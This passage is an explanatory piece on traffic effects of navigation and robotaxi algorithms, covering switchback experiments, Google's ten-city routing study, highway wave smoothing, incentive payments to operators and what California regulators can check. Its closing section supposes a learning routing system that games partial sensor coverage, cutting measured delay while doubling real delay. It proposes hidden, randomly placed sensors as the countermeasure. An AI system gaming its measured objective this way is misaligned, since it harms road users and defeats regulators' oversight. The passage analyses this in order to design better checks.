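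Longer periods reduce carry-over, but they leave fewer periods to compare. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) derives the best design for a given length of carry-over. A storm slows every trip on the same day, so a million trips that day are not a million independent observations. To be cautious, analysts usually treat each period as one data point. For data networks, Spang and colleagues suggest starting with day-long periods as a cautious choice. A day also seems sensible for roads, where most jams clear overnight.

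Some invented figures show how much data a small effect requires. If a city's average speed varies by 3% from day to day for unrelated reasons, then after six months, with 90 days of each version, the estimated effect will typically be off by

3% × √(2/90) ≈ 0.45 percentage points.

An improvement of a third of a percent would be too small to detect amid that noise. Averaging over ten cities cuts the typical error to about 0.14 points, provided the same disruptions don't hit all of them at once. Switching different cities on different days helps, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops designs that randomize each unit's schedule separately. Companies also often test several changes at the same time, a difficulty that *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) examines.

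A switchback also shows only the effects that the operator measures. If a navigation company records only its own users' trip times, it won't detect delays to other drivers, however carefully it alternates the days.

### Google's ten-city experiment

Google used a switchback experiment to test a different routing objective in ten major US cities and published the results in *Nature Cities* in 2026. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment as the first large-scale, real-world study of using navigation platforms to improve traffic.

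For each city, the researchers chose about 100 road segments that had recurring bottlenecks or heavy traffic at peak times. The routing algorithm penalized these segments more than usual on treatment days and ran unchanged on control days. Google alternated treatment and control days for six months and applied the change across the whole city instead of to randomly chosen trips.

Suppose the usual route takes 30 minutes and crosses a selected segment, while an alternative takes 30.5. If the algorithm adds a penalty of, say, one minute for the segment, it compares 31 with 30.5 and recommends the alternative. A driver whose alternative takes 35 minutes still gets the usual route. Google's version favored alternatives with similar travel times and road types, and it changed the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips.

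The penalty is a rough substitute for the marginal external cost. The simulated fleets in Ingolstadt and Provins learned from an estimate of the delay each car caused, whereas Google's researchers used past congestion to choose which segments to penalize. Their shortcut takes much less computation and is reasonable, because an extra car usually does the most harm where traffic is already heavy.

Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and fuel use per unit of distance fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. Across all the segments that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the morning and afternoon peaks. These are median estimates, averaged across cities, from a hierarchical Bayesian model. The estimate for each city and hour draws partly on the others, so the results are more informative about the ten cities together than about any one of them.

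Each driver gains little. At 30 mph, a 2% increase in speed saves about 2.4 seconds a mile, and a 0.35% increase saves about 0.4 seconds. But the savings add up across a city's traffic, and Arora and Kreidieh estimate that emissions could fall by thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year.

The 0.35% figure is more informative than the 2% figure because it includes the roads that received the diverted cars. If Google had only moved the congestion elsewhere, speeds would have risen on the targeted segments without improving overall. In Atlanta, the algorithm moved trips from the central highway onto a larger number of roads, mostly around the edge of the region, and each of these roads gained a little traffic.

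Higher speeds don't always mean shorter trips. A driver who covers 10 miles at 30 mph takes 20 minutes, while one who takes an 11-mile detour at 32 mph takes almost 21. A detour can likewise lower fuel use per mile while raising total fuel use. Detours are unlikely to have reversed the result, since Google changed so few trips and chose alternatives that took about as long. Arora and Kreidieh also report that travel times improved across the network.

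This is good evidence that an operator can reduce an external cost by changing what its algorithm counts. Google changed some costs in its algorithm by hand and could change them back the next day. It didn't have to retrain a learning system or persuade a government to charge drivers.

The improvement is much smaller than the few percent by which selfish and optimal routing typically differ in models. This is unsurprising, since 98% of trips kept their usual recommendation. A broader change might achieve more, but it might also send drivers on longer detours. The experiment doesn't show that Google will keep routing this way. In July 2026, Arora and Kreidieh wrote that the leading navigation products did not yet optimize routes for the whole system.

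### What the experiment leaves open

#### Would the gains last?

The test lasted six months, but each version ran for only a day at a time. A driver without the app could hardly notice that the highway was two seconds a mile faster every other day, let alone plan a commute around it. If Google left the new version on, some drivers might move back to the highway from other routes or hours, and people might make extra trips. Outsiders cancelled a small fleet's benefit in the same way in the earlier two-road example.

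The measured gain may therefore be larger than the lasting one. To find out, Google could leave the new version on for a year in some cities and off in others. But each city would then provide roughly one observation, and with five cities in each group, an effect of 0.35% would be very hard to detect.

#### What about people who live on the other roads?

Average speeds, like travel times, don't measure noise or danger to residents. Google's preference for similar types of road probably kept most highway traffic off small residential streets, but people also live beside some large roads.

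A Google Maps error unrelated to the experiment shows how badly a diversion can affect a few people. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reports that the app wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent drivers onto a single-track country road. Residents of three villages in Perthshire couldn't get out. An experiment that spreads small increases over many roads is very different, but a problem in three villages would barely change its average result.

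#### Did drivers consent?

Smith (2026), in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, a piece for the conservative site RedState, describes the new routes as slower, while Arora and Kreidieh say they take a similar time. Both can be right, because if the algorithm normally recommends the fastest route, an alternative chosen because of a penalty is usually expected to take slightly longer, perhaps by only a few seconds.

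Most drivers could still save time overall. Someone who loses 30 seconds on one trip in 50 has a net gain if each of the other 49 trips becomes one second faster. But a commuter whose usual route crosses a targeted segment might get the alternative route on every treatment day, while a neighbor whose route doesn't cross one never does.

Companies constantly change their algorithms without asking users, and ordinary navigation also delays people who never agreed to it. But a person who opens a navigation app probably expects it to put their own trip first. Google could address much of the objection by telling users when a recommendation takes other people's travel time into account and offering the fastest route alongside it.

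#### Can anyone check the result?

Arora and Kreidieh are software engineers at Google, which has an interest in showing that its app relieves congestion and controls the algorithm and much of the data. The result could still be right, and theory would predict a small gain from moving traffic off bottlenecks. The researchers selected cities partly for their congestion, so the same change might do less where roads are emptier. A city could check the result by comparing its own road sensor readings on treatment and control days, if Google gave it the dates.

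### Smoothing traffic on a Nashville highway

A car can affect other people through how it drives as well as which route it takes. In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly makes the driver behind brake a little harder, and so on, until cars farther back have to stop. This stop-and-go wave wastes fuel as each driver brakes and accelerates again.

A car can weaken the wave by leaving a larger gap and holding a steadier speed, and much of the benefit goes to the drivers behind. Most of the external effects described so far are costs, which lead an operator to do too much of something. Here the operator ignores a benefit to other drivers, so it may do too little to smooth traffic. An operator that designs cruise control only for its passengers' comfort has no reason to make it smooth the traffic behind.

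*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) demonstrated the idea with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 meters around, or about 12 meters of road per car. A stop-and-go wave formed even though the track had no junctions or obstacles. One car, driven either by software or by a trained driver, then damped it. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a run in which the wave became stable after about 90 seconds, faded soon after software took over the car's speed, and returned when a human took over again. This made it fairly clear that the controlled car had damped the wave.

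An open highway is harder, because drivers change lanes and new cars keep arriving. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research project tested 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* called it the largest traffic experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway to that point.

The researchers developed several kinds of controller. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one for this stretch of highway that learned from recordings of real trips. It uses information about traffic farther ahead, so a car can slow down gently before it reaches a queue. The paper reports notable fuel savings even when only a small share of cars have the controller, but those savings come from simulation.

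Other controllers followed rules that researchers wrote by hand. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) tested one on a single car in one of the highway's four lanes. They found that speeds varied less over time and differed less between vehicles. I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway, let them measure this for surrounding traffic as well as their own car. An operator that relied only on data from its own cars would have missed most of the benefit.

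The result shows that one car can smooth the traffic near it on a real highway, but not how much fuel 100 cars would save or whether traffic as a whole would move faster. Traffic waves also grow and fade on their own, so a comparison from one drive is weaker evidence than switching the algorithm repeatedly over many days.

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) later used the same cameras to study how much pollution smoothing could prevent. It reconstructs more than 500,000 trips by releasing a virtual car into the recorded traffic every four seconds. These trips cover a much wider range of stop-and-go driving than a single test could, but the paper estimates the possible benefit of removing waves, not the benefit the CIRCLES cars achieved.

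*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) assesses a different approach on Interstate 24, in which a learned system sets the speed limits shown to drivers. This approach needs no specially equipped cars, but it needs drivers to respond to the signs. Researchers could test either approach with a switchback experiment, running the controllers on some mornings and not others while the roadside cameras record everyone's speed.

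## What operators would accept and regulators can check

An experiment can show that a changed algorithm helps a city, but the company still has to decide whether to keep the change. If the change makes its service slightly worse, some customers may switch to a rival that hasn't made it. If a regulator requires the change, somebody has to check that the company made it.

### Would a firm change if its rival didn't?

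Suppose two robotaxi firms, A and B, serve the same city. A firm that adopts a corrected objective saves road users delay worth $10,000 a day. Each firm's own cars get 20% of that saving, whichever firm made the change. Adopting costs a firm $2,000 a day, and if its rival doesn't adopt too, the firm also loses some customers and $1,000 of daily profit to the rival. The table shows how each firm's daily profit changes compared with neither adopting.

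| | B keeps its private objective | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its private objective | A: $0, B: $0 | A: +$3,000, B: −$1,000 |
| A adopts | A: −$1,000, B: +$3,000 | A: +$2,000, B: +$2,000 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $1,000 more by keeping its private objective, whatever the other does, so neither gives it up, although both would be better off if both did.

Whether a firm profits from adopting depends on how much of the congestion saving goes to its own cars. If each firm's cars get more than 30% of the saving, a firm profits from adopting even when its rival does nothing. Between 10% and 30%, the firms face the dilemma above. Below 10%, both firms would lose money by adopting together, because almost all of the benefit goes to other drivers, though society would still gain $8,000 a day from each firm that adopted. A robotaxi fleet with a few percent of a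 street's traffic falls below the 10% threshold.

Even a fleet with a large share of traffic doesn't necessarily gain from correcting its routes. If it already minimizes its cars' total travel time, it has made the changes that lower that total, and any further correction would raise it. The easy gains are available to a firm whose software routes each car separately, as in the Ingolstadt simulations.

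As in the circling example, a small correction costs a firm little profit if its rival doesn't react, even counting customers who might leave. For larger corrections, a rule that binds both firms helps because neither loses customers by complying. In the 20% case, both firms should support such a rule. A private agreement could achieve the same result, but firms that agree to run fewer empty cars may also be agreeing to longer waits and higher fares.

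### Paying operators to meet a target

A city could also pay operators to change what they do. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) calculates the least a city would have to pay a robotaxi company and a transit agency. The city chooses what each operator should do and promises payments that depend on what they actually do. It can't fine them or forbid anything. The underlying theory, k-implementation, comes from a 2003 paper by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz.

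Write Uᵢ(z) for operator i's profit when everyone follows the target z, and Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) for its profit when it does x while the others keep to the target. (For a transit agency, U can include goals other than profit.) The least the city can pay a deviating operator is zero. To keep operator i on target, the payment Vᵢ must therefore satisfy

Uᵢ(z) + Vᵢ ≥ Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ)

for every alternative x. The smallest such payment is the most that the operator could gain by deviating alone. Adding these gains over all operators gives the minimum total,

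k(z) = Σᵢ [maxₓ Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)].

In the two-firm game, suppose the target is for both firms to adopt. A firm that deviates alone earns $3,000 instead of $2,000, so the city has to pay each firm $1,000 to adopt. If the city promises to raise the payment to slightly more, say $1,100, for a firm that adopts when its rival doesn't, neither firm has to guess what the other will do. Adopting is then at least as good as not adopting if the rival adopts, and $100 better if it doesn't. If both adopt, the city never pays the $1,100.

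The payment can look generous, because both firms already earn $2,000 more at the target than before, and the city pays each another $1,000 not to exploit the other's restraint. A charge of $1,100 a day on any firm that kept its private objective would also make both firms drop it, without costing the city anything. But payments are easier to enforce, because the city can withhold them from an operator that doesn't comply.

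#### The Manhattan case study

Li and colleagues applied the method to 15,364 trips from Manhattan taxi records between 9 and 11 a.m. on May 15, 2024. In their model, one robotaxi company sets fares, routes and repositioning, and the transit agency decides how often subway trains run. Travelers choose between robotaxis and the subway. The city wants to minimize the combined cost of road delay, transit passengers' time and both operators' expenses.

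If each operator instead did what was best for itself, assuming the other stayed on target, this social cost would rise by 6% to 7% in light traffic and by 34% in heavy traffic. The table gives rounded figures for the payments needed to prevent that.

| Other traffic, as a share of road capacity | Payment to the robotaxi company | Payment to the transit agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $31,700 | $9,200 | $40,900 |
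| 50% | $28,000 | $8,400 | $36,300 |
| 100% | $35,800 | $8,600 | $44,500 |

The total is between $2.40 and $2.90 per trip, but the reason for it changes with traffic. On empty streets, robotaxis are much faster than the subway, so the target assigns them many riders, while the company would rather charge more and carry fewer. On crowded streets, the company ignores much of the delay its cars cause, so it wants more riders than the target assigns. The transit agency would run too many trains in light traffic and too few in heavy traffic.

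Getting very close to the minimum social cost is expensive. In light traffic, reaching a social cost 5.5% above the minimum takes $35,600, while reaching 0.2% above it takes $163,900. The stricter target also requires negative fares (paying people to ride) on almost half of the routes. A city would probably do better to accept a somewhat higher social cost.

The case study shows that the calculation is feasible for a large network, but the dollar figures depend on a simplified market in which other traffic never responds to the robotaxis and the company has no competing fleet. On empty streets, much of the payment compensates a monopolist for not overcharging, and a competitor or a fare cap might prevent overcharging at lower cost. The method also assumes that the city knows each operator's objective, but an operator whose payment equals its gain from deviating has a reason to exaggerate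 that gain.

### What a regulator has to observe

In Li and colleagues' scheme, the city would use trip records and the cars' paths to check that the robotaxi company met its target. Without the paths, it could use the fleet's total hours and miles and travel times on the road network. Several ways of running the fleet could produce the same totals, but in the model all would have the same social cost. The city might pay more than necessary, but it would still get the result it wanted.

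Other corrections need different evidence.

| Correction | What the regulator has to observe | Possible outside check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage charge | Miles driven, by place and time if the rate varies | Odometers and roadside cameras | Cars crawl to save miles |
| Cruising limit | When each car is on the road, and whether it has a passenger | Trip receipts and street counts | The company relabels idle cars |
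| Training requirement | The reward, the traffic model behind it and the software in use | Road sensors during a switchback experiment | The system learns badly from a good reward |

A flat mileage charge is the easiest to check because it requires only an odometer reading. A requirement to train the software with a penalty for delaying others is the hardest. A regulator could confirm that the code includes the required penalty and still not know whether traffic improved, since giving more weight to others' delays sometimes made traffic worse in the Ingolstadt and Provins simulations. The company could also change the software after the inspection.

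Testing the result with a switchback experiment and the city's own sensors would avoid some of these problems. However, Google needed ten cities to measure an improvement of about a third of a percent. A small fleet's effect would probably be undetectable this way, so a regulator would have to inspect the software and test it in simulation instead.

### What California collects

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which receives the mileage reports described earlier, decides whether robotaxi companies can carry passengers. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether their cars can drive on public roads.

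The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* explains what companies must file each quarter. Even companies in the pilot program report each car's miles in passenger service, its miles to pickups, its waiting time between trips and the number of passengers on each trip. Larger services file more detailed data, including incidents in which a car stopped when it should have been moving. For the second quarter of 2026, Waymo was the only company in the full deployment program to file a report.

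The public sees much less than the CPUC does. A company that claims confidentiality also submits a public version with the disputed cells redacted. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of every deployment report since the first, which covered spring 2022. In August 2026, the CPUC still listed all of these claims as under review, so the oldest of the redacted data had been withheld from the public for about four years, just as if the CPUC had approved the claims.

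A decision to publish doesn't guarantee publication either. The CPUC voted in August 2025 to release safety reports on Uber and Lyft but still hadn't released them the following June (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn't*). In October, a local transportation leader again called for the release of collision and assault data (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

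Waymo's unredacted monthly totals are still useful. Abdelhalim used them to calculate the empty mileage described earlier and an average of about 1.4 passengers per trip. Waymo's cars had a passenger aboard for 53.6% of their miles. If trip length doesn't depend on group size, they provided roughly 0.75 passenger miles for every mile they drove, compared with one for a person driving alone.

Quarterly totals can't show which streets the cars used. On November 11, 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways after several had entered a construction closure, as Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. Trips that would have used a freeway must now take other roads. Waymo's next quarterly report, due on February 1, 2027, should help show whether the average trip became longer, but unless Waymo discloses more than usual,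 the public won't learn which streets got the extra cars.

Company reports can also contain mistakes. Waymo corrected its mileage for three reporting periods in 2021 and 2022 because it had included test driving and cars that only its employees could hail. Zoox, another robotaxi company, corrected its passenger counts in February 2026. The CPUC's page describes these as errors, and nothing on it suggests that the companies were gaming the rules. A mileage charge should cover test driving, though, because a car on a test drive delays traffic as much as one available to customers.

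Some categories depend on judgment. Waymo told the CPUC that it can't always be certain whether a stopped car needed help from remote staff unless an expert reviews the incident. A rule based on such a category would be harder to check than one based on miles.

### Finding a fleet in the traffic

A city that can't get a fleet's data might try to infer the fleet's routes from traffic counts. Jamróz and Kucharski worked out when this is possible in theory. They assume the city knows the total traffic on each route, how travel times respond to traffic, and the fleet's size and objective. From these, the city tries to infer how many of the cars on each route belong to the fleet.

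The inference works backward from the fleet's best choice. A selfish fleet that uses both of Pigou's roads divides its cars so that one more car would add the same amount to the fleet's total travel time on either road. With f fleet cars on the narrow road and x cars there in all, this means

x + f = 1.

Suppose the city counts 80% of all traffic on the narrow road and knows the fleet has 40% of all cars. Then f is 0.2, so half the fleet is on each road, as in the earlier example.

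Jamróz and Kucharski proved that, under mild conditions on travel times, the answer is unique whenever the fleet gives its own travel time more weight than other drivers' time. The answer may not be unique if the fleet weights them equally. A fleet that minimizes everyone's travel time adjusts its routes to other drivers' choices, so on Pigou's roads it aims for half the total traffic on each. The city would see the same totals whether the fleet had put all its cars on the long road or split them evenly, because other drivers could have made up the difference.

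They consider this failure less worrying because a city has less need to detect a helpful fleet, but it is a serious problem for a regulator checking that a fleet is helpful. The method takes the fleet's objective as given and can't confirm it. An even split could also come from a selfish fleet that sent all its cars down the narrow road on a day when most other drivers took the long one.

Counting errors also affect the city's estimate of f. If the city counts 84% of traffic on the narrow road instead of the actual 80%, its estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.16, an error of a fifth. If the fleet gave other drivers' time half the weight it gives its own, the same miscount would shift the estimate three times as much. The theory also assumes a single fleet that correctly predicts what other drivers will do that day.

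Robotaxis are easy to recognize on camera, so a city could count them directly. The method would be more useful for monitoring a navigation service that coordinates its users' routes, since their cars look like everyone else's. It estimates only how many of those cars use each route and doesn't identify them.

### When the measured cost falls and the real one rises

Operators can also improve a measured figure without reducing the harm behind it, as Uber and Lyft may have done with their driver lockouts in New York. A learning system could do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose a city has traffic sensors on a main street but not on a side street. A trip on the main street takes 10 minutes and delays other people by a total of 1 minute, while a trip on the side street takes 10.5 minutes and delays them by 2. The main street is better overall, with a total of 11 minutes compared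 with 12.5. But a system trained to minimize its own travel time plus the measured delay would count only 10.5 minutes for the side street, so it would learn to go that way, reducing the measured delay to zero but doubling the real delay.

Instead of paying for sensors on every street, the city could move a smaller number around at random and not tell the operator where they are. If each street has a sensor half the time, the city can double the delay it measures when calculating the penalty. The average penalty is then 1 minute on the main street and 2 on the side street, which matches the real delay, so the system has no reason to prefer the side street. This works only if the operator can't find out where the sensors are before choosing a route.
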